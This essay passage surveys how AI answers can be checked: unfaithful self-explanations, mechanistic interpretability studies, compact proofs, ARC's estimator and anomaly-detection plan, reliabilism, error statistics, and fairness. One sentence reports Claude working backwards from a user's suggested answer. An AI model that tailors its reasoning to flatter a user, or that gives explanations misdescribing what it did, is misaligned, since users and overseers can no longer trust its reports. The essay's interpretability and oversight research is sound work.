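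That advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent and those from outside models gave 31.7, so a model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide most of the benefit. The remaining difference may not require a memory of the original computation. A model that explains a decision may in effect judge the case again, and because its weights are the same, it will tend to emphasise the same details.

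Sarkar's claim of impossibility therefore looks wrong, but his practical advice is still good. He suggests that a system asked to explain itself should warn the user that it can't report how it worked, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The user can evaluate those arguments whether or not the system used them to produce the answer.

### When an unfaithful explanation is still usable

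To decide whether faithfulness matters, a reader can suppose that the system reached its answer in an entirely different way and ask whether the explanation would still show that the answer is right. It would for 36 + 59, because the reader can do the carrying. The same is true for a factor of 91 or a Lean proof of the right statement. In these cases the reader can use the explanation even if tests have shown it to be unfaithful.

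Some explanations would no longer establish the answer if they misdescribed what the system did. The reader is using these as evidence about the system, so they need to be faithful. An unfaithful explanation gives the reader no reason to accept a diagnosis they can't check, and it can't show an engineer why the system made a mistake. It also isn't enough for someone whom a company has refused credit, because the EU court requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied.

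## Recovering a checkable procedure from a trained network

When a doctor can't check a network's diagnosis, it would help to have a written description of the procedure the network follows. A checker could then judge that procedure as they would judge a program that a person wrote. *Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and *activations*, the intermediate values it produces on the way to an answer.

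A complete record of any network's arithmetic is available from the start, but it doesn't help much. As with the printout for 8191, a reader can't tell from it which operations matter or what the network would do with a different number.

The other is a table of the network's output for every possible input. It predicts the network perfectly, but only because someone has already run the network on every input. The table also soon becomes too large to write out. Prompts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

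A useful explanation must be shorter than the table and still predict its entries. It should also match what happens inside the network, because a short rule that fits every tested input may fail on an untested one.

### A network that adds modulo 113

The standard example is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50 it should answer 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network is useful to researchers because they can test their account of how it works on all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Checking its answers doesn't require looking inside it, since the rule for the right answers fits on one line.

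The network was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind today's language models. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised part of the table. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. By then it must have contained something more general than a list of examples.

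Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotation, as on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 60, the position of 2, which is correct because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

The network's circle has 113 positions instead of 12. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines two numbers with the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. For the inputs *a* and *b*, the score is approximately

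score(*c*) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the weight of each wave. A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. All five waves do so together when *c* is the remainder of *a* + *b*, so the correct answer scores highest.

A single wave would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but it would leave little room for error. With *k* = 14 alone, 37, the correct answer to 100 + 50, would score 1, and the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998. The other four waves widen the gap. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score only about 1.4.

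This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores. But a formula can fit the outputs even if the network computes them in another way. Nanda and colleagues therefore used *ablation*, removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. The network's error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, but fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

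They also tested individual neurons, the units that make up the network's layers, and found that 433 of the 512 in one layer each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the error by only 3 per cent and didn't change the accuracy. Removing the signals for the five frequencies from that layer's output made the network worse than random guessing. The account is incomplete, because the other 79 neurons fit such formulas less well, but these replacement and removal tests are good evidence that the network adds by rotation.

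*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the method in another network, which does the same kind of sum with pictures of numbers. Multiplication seemed to need a messier method, because networks trained to multiply appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed those networks with a tool suited to addition.

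The researchers had missed that remainders can be multiplied by adding exponents. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, the product of 2 and 6 has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, because 12 − 7 = 5. Once the researchers labelled each number by its exponent, they saw that the network multiplied by doing addition on a circle. A network that looks incomprehensible may therefore have a simple mechanism that nobody has yet described in the right terms.

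### One task, several mechanisms

Two networks can learn the same table in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the rotation method. In the other, they fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it used the point halfway between the two numbers being added.

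On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 5 and 9 is toward 7, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 is in the opposite direction, toward 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through 1 and 7. A network can therefore add two numbers on the clock by working out which line their midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza method because the regions around these lines look like slices.

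The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. With one circle it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

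This weakness also helps identify which method a network uses. Unlike a rotation network, a Pizza network should give lower scores to correct answers when the inputs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the rotation formula for about 75 per cent. The final answers alone couldn't have shown which method the network used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, so whether they count as different depends partly on how much detail the explanation includes.

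A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same results through different intermediate steps.

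The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible *circuit*, a part of the network that might do the whole job. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, about 536 different sequences of logical steps were consistent with each circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers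 grew from two neurons to five.

XOR is an extreme case because an explanation can be tested on only four possible inputs (apart from the small random noise added in training). The addition network had 12,769 inputs, and measurements of its activations could distinguish rotation from Pizza. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logical functions at once. They accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why they don't.

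If two explanations predict the same output for every input the network will ever receive, a checker can use either. Which one is true matters when they predict different outputs for an input nobody has tried, or when an engineer wants to know which part of the network to repair. Passing today's interpretability tests shows only that an explanation is one of those that fit the test results.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

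Researchers can test an explanation more strictly by using it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the 151 networks. But this proof is again a table of all inputs, and it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations for each network.

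Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism inside one network, then confirmed it in the others with measurements. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 20, 41, 17 almost all the attention goes to 41.

A *compact proof* uses such a mechanism to avoid checking every case. The network's output is roughly an average of what each number contributes, weighted by attention. If the network outputs 41 when the other places hold only 5s, and also when they hold only 20s, then it outputs 41 when they hold a mixture of the two. So the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than checking every case. The guarantee is weaker, because the proof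 shows only that the accuracy is at least 95.3 per cent, and the true figure is higher.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table shows four of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
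| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking those lists one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining the network's parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees shrink because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the mechanism leaves unexplained. In the last row, for example, the proof finds the worst case for each part of the network separately, so it may assume that the same number in the list is 5 for one part and 60 for another, which is impossible. The strategy in the third row reduces this problem by first taking out each part's average effect.

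A compact proof can measure how good an explanation is. If the explanation misses something important, the proof has to be longer or the guarantee weaker. Among the networks Gross and colleagues studied, a proof of the same length generally guaranteed more when attention depended almost purely on the size of the numbers, as their explanation claimed. A bad explanation may sound right to a person, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because the argument behind each proof strategy holds for any weights the network might have.

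*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements, such as two successive shuffles of five cards. Its own explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. According to the paper, those earlier explanations had left part of the networks' behaviour unexplained.

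The approach has worked only on very small networks, partly because small errors add up. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately and then assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out in practice. Researchers have also had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as another bottleneck.

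Even a good guarantee doesn't verify a particular answer. A proof that a network is right on at least 95.3 per cent of lists allows it to be wrong on almost 790,000 of them, and a user's list could be one of those. The proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for diagnosing a scan.

### Extracting a program

A checker could do more with a mechanism written as an ordinary program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, software designed to produce such a program automatically. MIPS trains a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a set of internal values after each. It then searches those values for a simple pattern.

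When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded sets of internal values fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can store two binary digits, which turned out to be the digit to write and the digit to carry. MIPS listed how these digits change at each step and searched for the shortest formulas that fit. The Python program it produced adds column by column. In each column, it takes one digit from each number and the carry, writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

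Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make a mistake on an untested input. A user who wants a verified sum should therefore run the program instead of the network.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that was given examples of the same tasks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The figure of 32 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and many of the tasks are nearly the same. Eleven of the 32 involve either adding up the last few numbers or repeating a number from a few steps earlier.

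The method failed on some networks because noise put a few wrong entries into the list of steps, so no simple formula fitted. It failed on others, such as those that had to find the most frequent number, because they used values that vary continuously and never settle into clusters. The idea of treating a recurrent network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states is much older. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, traces it to 1992 work by Giles and colleagues.

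Language models today are mostly transformers, which MIPS doesn't cover. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. With one simplifying assumption, the translation can be exact. But the exact program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is no easier to read than the record of the network's arithmetic.

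Huang and colleagues therefore shorten the program in a second step. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "find the position where this symbol also occurs". The resulting programs are often short enough to read. One finds the majority symbol by counting the symbols, and another checks brackets by tracking how many are open.

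This often worked for networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training. It failed for networks that couldn't, which suggests that they contained no simple program to find. Even the successful programs may only approximate the networks, because Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The two may therefore differ on up to 100 of every 1,000 inputs, and a proof that the program is correct would not show whether the network's answers to those inputs are correct.

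### Stand-ins for large language models

No one has recovered a complete procedure from a large language model. One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to stand in for parts of the model. The stand-in has many more units, called *features*, but only a few are active at a time, and people can usually describe what each responds to.

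To explain one answer, researchers trace the features in the stand-in that led to it, as Anthropic did for 36 + 59, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. The stand-in doesn't match the model exactly, so they add a correction for the prompt they are studying. This makes the stand-in's numbers match the model's but doesn't explain what the stand-in missed. The correction also applies only to that prompt, so the graph may not describe what the model does with a different one.

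Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these explanations are in five small language models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. In one example, the most active features for a request about culture were about growing a pathogen. When the request was reworded slightly, the most active features were about workplace culture instead. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second, even though they meant the same thing.

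To measure such changes, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a rewording. They divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list, so two lists with 10 features in common would score 10/30 = 0.33. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average score across a model's layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. After a full paraphrase, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, where 0.13 means that fewer than 5 of the original 20 features remained.

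Some of this comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. An accurate account of it would have to change in those cases too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the stand-ins' output could differ from the model's values. The gap grew so large in GPT-2's later layers that they doubted the features there still had any meaningful interpretation.

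Ladner and Althoff narrowed this gap by retraining one of GPT-2's stand-ins on altered inputs, which lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would provably stay active under rewording. Their proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because the available tools can't yet handle a whole model.

An attribution graph can still reveal a problem, as one did when Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. But the graph describes how a stand-in for the model processes one prompt, so it is far from a procedure that a checker could apply to new questions.

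### An explanation that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, no longer requires that people understand the explanation. It wants a program, the *estimator*, that uses a network's weights and an explanation of their structure to predict how the network will behave. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation might contain about a trillion numbers. Like the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, it would be too long for a person to read.

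ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view of the plan, describes how this might work. Software would monitor the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. The estimator would use that record to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the network until the estimate was low enough.

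Ordinary testing estimates such a rate by running the network on a sample of inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. That is risky if the network behaves well on nearly all inputs but very badly on a few. ARC wants an estimator that doesn't rely on this assumption.

ARC illustrates the difference with the question of how many numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do, sampling would suggest 52 per cent for the whole range. ARC's alternative starts by expecting that about half do, and assumes that the result for one number is no guide to the others. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimate for the whole range stays almost exactly at 50 per cent.

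For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. The algorithm calculates the statistics of each layer's values from those of the previous layer. Unlike a random network, a trained network contains a learned procedure, and the estimator would need an explanation of that procedure to account for it.

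In the post, ARC says it has no clear definition of the kind of estimate it wants. It also doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and pass it to the estimator, and it calls continued failure to understand one "a huge red flag".

Another obstacle is that most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in practice beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could recover its mechanism. ARC plans to watch the training for this reason.

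ARC has to learn about a network's inputs from samples, because nobody can calculate from the network's weights how often people ask for homework help. The post argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the inputs to look good to the network's developers, as training may have done to the network itself. Researchers have done little work on how to combine sampled facts about the inputs with an estimate that uses no samples of the network's behaviour.

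An estimate from such a system would also be weaker than a proof, because it would rest on a chain of plausible assumptions, like the one about prime factors. ARC accepts that these assumptions can fail badly. Its researchers expect each failure to have a reason that a better explanation could include, but they haven't proved this.

Most of the plan concerns how a network behaves on average. Deciding whether to accept a single answer would require another tool, which ARC calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It would detect when an output looks good but came from a different mechanism than the one that normally produces good outputs. According to the post, nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

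## Judging answers for which no accepted procedure exists

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to predict several facts about patients, including their sex, from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network gave a randomly picked man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly picked woman's 97 per cent of the time. Ophthalmologists had no method for telling a patient's sex from these photographs, and the 26 whom Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* did no better than chance.

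Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a similar network without writing any code. They used Google's automated software to train it on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and it correctly identified the person's sex in 86.5 per cent of 1,287 later photographs. Nobody can fully state the procedure that such networks follow. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) reports that the features behind these predictions are still hard to identify, even with heat maps that highlight the most influential parts of a photograph.

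A user can still check the network's answer against the patient's records, but has no derivation to check. The records can also be wrong. In one of Korot and colleagues' test photographs, the patient's recorded sex differed from the result of a genetic test, which the network's answer matched. The match may have been luck, since the network was wrong about one photograph in seven.

A forecast is hard to judge when it is made because no record can confirm it yet. Suppose a neural network examines an image of a healthy woman's retina and predicts that she will have a heart attack within ten years. The best evidence is how earlier forecasts turned out, but those probably came from an older system and concerned people who received different treatment. If her doctor prescribes a drug and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the drug worked.

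### Justified belief without a derivation

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in believing an AI's answer even when nobody can explain how the AI reached it. They build on Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

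*Computational reliabilism*, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, applies this idea to computers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives a current definition. A person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, meaning that it usually gives adequate results in the kinds of cases where people use it. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the system's steps.

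Reliability comes in degrees, and Ferrario and colleagues group the evidence for it into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes the system's accuracy, its typical errors, and how well it handles new kinds of cases. The second is how well the system fits the knowledge and standards of its field. The third is scrutiny by other people through audits, public criticism, and reports of failures.

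The field's knowledge matters because a high test score can be misleading. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if the system did well in a test, a computational reliabilist would reject it, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

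The retinal network had little support of this kind at first, because doctors knew of no differences that would make the task possible. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* later reported that women's retinal photographs are greener and bluer on average, and that their optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is more oval. Among young adults, a formula combining such measurements ranked a random man and woman correctly about 78 per cent of the time. This makes it more plausible that the network also responds to real differences between eyes, rather than to a quirk of one collection of photographs.

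The evidence must also concern whatever produces the final answer. When a doctor sees the network's output before deciding, Ferrario and colleagues assess the doctor and the network together. The doctor may correct some of the network's mistakes but may reject some of its right answers, so the network's accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable the diagnosis is.

### What 300 correct answers prove

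A *track record* is the measured rate of correct answers on past cases of the same kind. A system that has answered 300 test cases without a mistake may still have a true error rate above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes can, by chance, make none in a test.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A system with that error rate would get all 300 cases right about one time in 20, and a worse system would do so less often. When a system makes no errors in 300 cases, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent.

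The 95 per cent means that if a system's error rate is above the limit, the test will clear it at most 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on how common bad systems are among those tested.

If a test finds no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Thirty cases give a limit of about 10 per cent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 per cent. A single error in 300 cases raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

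This calculation fails if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the 300 photographs include ten of each of 30 patients, and the system gets each patient's photographs either all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 30 independent cases, so the limit is about 10 per cent.

Selective reporting can also make a record look better than it is. If a company tests 20 unrelated systems that each have an error rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets all 300 cases right. A customer who hears only about that system will overestimate the strength of this evidence. The company should test its chosen system again on new cases.

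### When the cases change

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. Suppose 20 of the 300 patients had a diseased retina, and the system was right about all of them. The limit for patients like these is about 14 per cent, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049. A system that was wrong about one diseased retina in ten would still get all 20 right about 12 per cent of the time. The testers would need about 300 patients with diseased retinas to bring the limit for this group down to 1 per cent.

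Korot and colleagues found a large difference of this kind when they tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the patients were older, many had eye disease, and the camera was a different model. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent. The network was right about 123 of the 144 photographs (85.4 per cent) that showed no disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina, but only 75 of the 108 (69.4 per cent) that did. A doctor who relied on the original accuracy figure would have expected about 15 mistakes in those 108 photographs, but the network made 33.

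Predicting sex from fundus photographs has also proved difficult in other hospital patients. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population. Its network ranked a random man and woman correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for Google's. The patients may not account for the whole difference, because the networks and their training data also differed.

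Someone who wants to rely on a track record must therefore decide which past cases resemble the new one. A patient might be over 80, have foveal disease, and be photographed with a camera the hospital bought last week. The record for all patients is large but may not apply to her, and it may include nobody exactly like her. Statistics can't settle which similarities matter, so the user needs some knowledge of eyes and cameras.

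### A good average and a single answer

One objection to computational reliabilism is that a system's high average accuracy isn't a reason to believe a particular answer. If a system gives 1,000 answers with an error rate of 1 per cent, the user has the same reason to believe the ten or so wrong answers as the right ones. If each answer came with a derivation, a checker could look for a step that fails.

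Ferrario and colleagues accept that a reliable system will sometimes be wrong. They say its reliability gives users *defeasible* reasons to accept its answers, meaning that other evidence can outweigh them. If the network classifies a patient as male and a genetic test shows otherwise, the doctor should believe the test. Without such evidence, users can sensibly accept an answer that has a 99 per cent chance of being right, just as people accept a thermometer's reading without knowing how thermometers work.

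That reply justifies acting on the answer but doesn't verify it. If the system reports its confidence in each answer, the user can rely on its average accuracy over cases more like the current one. Testers can then check whether answers given with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time, and the system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. This average still doesn't verify the individual answer.

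Buijsman describes a related defence by Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If doctors reject an accurate system because nobody can explain it, they may miss diseases it would have found. The comparison with medicine is fair because a drug trial is also a track record, although a software company can quickly replace a network after it has been tested, whereas a drug remains the same chemical.

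### Predicting well without finding the cause

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect track record combined with a perfectly faithful explanation of the network wouldn't show that the network works as the real phenomenon does. A reliability test compares the network's predictions with actual outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the network, so neither examines what causes those outcomes.

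For example, suppose a network predicts heart disease from retinal photographs, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on how dim the photographs are. A photograph may be dim because the patient has a cloudy lens, and both cloudy lenses and heart disease are common in old age. The network may then predict well even though the cloudy lens has no effect on the heart. If a surgeon replaced the lens, the predicted risk would fall while the real risk stayed the same.

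Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a good record can be enough for someone who only wants a prediction. They object to combining the record with an explanation to support claims about causes. However, what a network relies on can also affect how long its record remains useful. The network in the example would become less accurate if lens operations became common, and someone who knew what it relied on could predict this.

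Oh and Jin also allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing with other evidence. Delavari and colleagues did something similar by teaching their 26 ophthalmologists to recognise retinal features that the researchers had found using the network. The doctors became significantly better at telling a patient's sex. Their improvement supports the claim that the features differ between men and women, but it doesn't show why they differ.

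### What people are owed when a system judges them

Suppose a welfare office's staff wrongly refuse 5 per cent of eligible applicants, while an opaque system would wrongly refuse 2 per cent. Judged by results, the system is better. Buijsman compares this reasoning to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, under which a trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

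Other philosophers reply that people are owed more than a good chance of the right result. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to present their interests, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that power over others is legitimate only if those who exercise it explain their decisions. Both arguments would still apply if the error rate fell from 2 per cent to zero.

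Maya Krishnan, who doubts that systems need to be explainable, points out that testers can detect discrimination by comparing results for different groups, without knowing how the system works. But those comparisons don't help someone dispute the reasoning in her own case. For example, an applicant may agree that she changed jobs three times but argue that this shows ambition rather than instability. She can't argue this effectively if nobody knows whether the job changes counted against her.

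Buijsman agrees that people can challenge the use of a system in general if the organisation using it publishes the system's purpose, error rates and known biases. He thinks they also need to be able to challenge individual decisions, which requires the organisation to explain the decision but not necessarily the system. If an official uses an opaque system to find relevant evidence and then decides for reasons she can state, the applicant can challenge those reasons.

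Buijsman also concedes that an argument based only on results favours using an opaque system if it gives better results even after counting people's misuse of it and the difficulty of correcting its mistakes. The fairness objection then depends on whether people value a chance to be heard for its own sake. European law already gives some weight to that chance, as in the case of the woman refused a phone contract.

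### How astronomers might admit an opaque method

Astronomers who make an image of a black hole can't travel there to check whether it is right. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they collect only a small part of the information needed for an image. Many different images fit the same data, so imaging programs have to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that brightness changes smoothly.

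The Event Horizon Telescope's scientists compare images from several programs and trust the features that appear in most of them. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, the programs consistently produced a ring. The bright spots on the ring moved when the scientists changed the program or its settings, so they treated the positions of those spots as products of the method.

This work is slow, and the scientists published an image from their 2018 data only in 2024. Trained networks could be much faster. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) set out when astronomers should trust such a method. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and astronomers should keep track of any bias the method introduces. They should first test it on objects already studied with accepted methods. When they use it on other objects or to see finer detail,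 its results should agree with those of independent methods. Under these conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to explain the network.

The requirement for varied training data addresses an observed failure. In one cited study, a network learned to use the properties of a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its simulated universe contained, to within about 10 per cent. But it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Testing it only on the first set would not have revealed the problem.

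A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive shows how people can check an opaque method's results. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network whose workings they couldn't inspect. It reported 2,487 new trails. The researchers examined them and confirmed 1,701, so nearly a third didn't pass. The network's opacity did little harm because an expert could look at each picture. But the researchers checked only the trails it reported, so they couldn't find any it had missed.

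Doboszewski and Elder are more cautious about PRIMO, a machine-learning method that used the data behind the original image of the M87 black hole to produce one twice as sharp. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images which fine details usually accompany which broad shapes. It then used the broad shapes in the real data to fill in details that the telescope couldn't capture. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, which astronomers can compare with earlier images.

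No independent method can yet confirm the extra detail in the sharper image, so Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from it. PRIMO's simulations also use an estimate of the black hole's mass that comes partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it appears. The problem is worse for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because none of the simulations matched all 11 observations that scientists used to test them. A method trained on those simulations could reproduce their errors.

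Doboszewski and Elder's conditions explain how scientists can use methods they already accept to justify trusting an opaque one. The conditions help much less when there is no accepted method and nobody knows any of the outcomes. The retinal network passes a version of their test because its answers can be checked against patients' records. A new system's ten-year forecasts can't pass until the ten years are up for enough of them.

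### Using an answer that nobody can derive

Sometimes the user can replace the question with one that has an accepted procedure. A laboratory can determine a patient's genetic sex from DNA, so a doctor doesn't need the retinal network to learn it. Instead of asking whether a woman will have a heart attack within ten years, her doctor can ask whether her blood pressure is high and measure it. The answer to this narrower question may be enough to decide whether she needs treatment, though it doesn't establish whether she will have a heart attack.

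A user can also treat the answer as a lead and check it with an ordinary test. Buijsman describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, but it doesn't determine whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system.

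In a Swedish breast-screening study that Buijsman cites, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images separately, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This took less work than using two radiologists and found more cancers. The further tests can correct a false alarm, but a woman whom neither flags does not get them, so confidence in her result still depends on how often the radiologist and the system both miss a cancer.

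If neither approach is possible, the user may have to rely on the track record and should state its limits. For the retinal network, this would include naming the camera, the range of patients and the software version, and giving the separate results for people with eye disease. A doctor at Moorfields could easily have misapplied a statement such as "86.5 per cent accurate", which omits all of these details.

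The user can also restrict the system to decisions where a mistake does little harm. Buijsman gives the example of a health insurer whose system pays claims automatically if they score highly enough. An employee examines every other claim without the system's help, so the company can give a human reason for each refusal. A mistaken automatic payment costs the insurer money but does not harm the customer.

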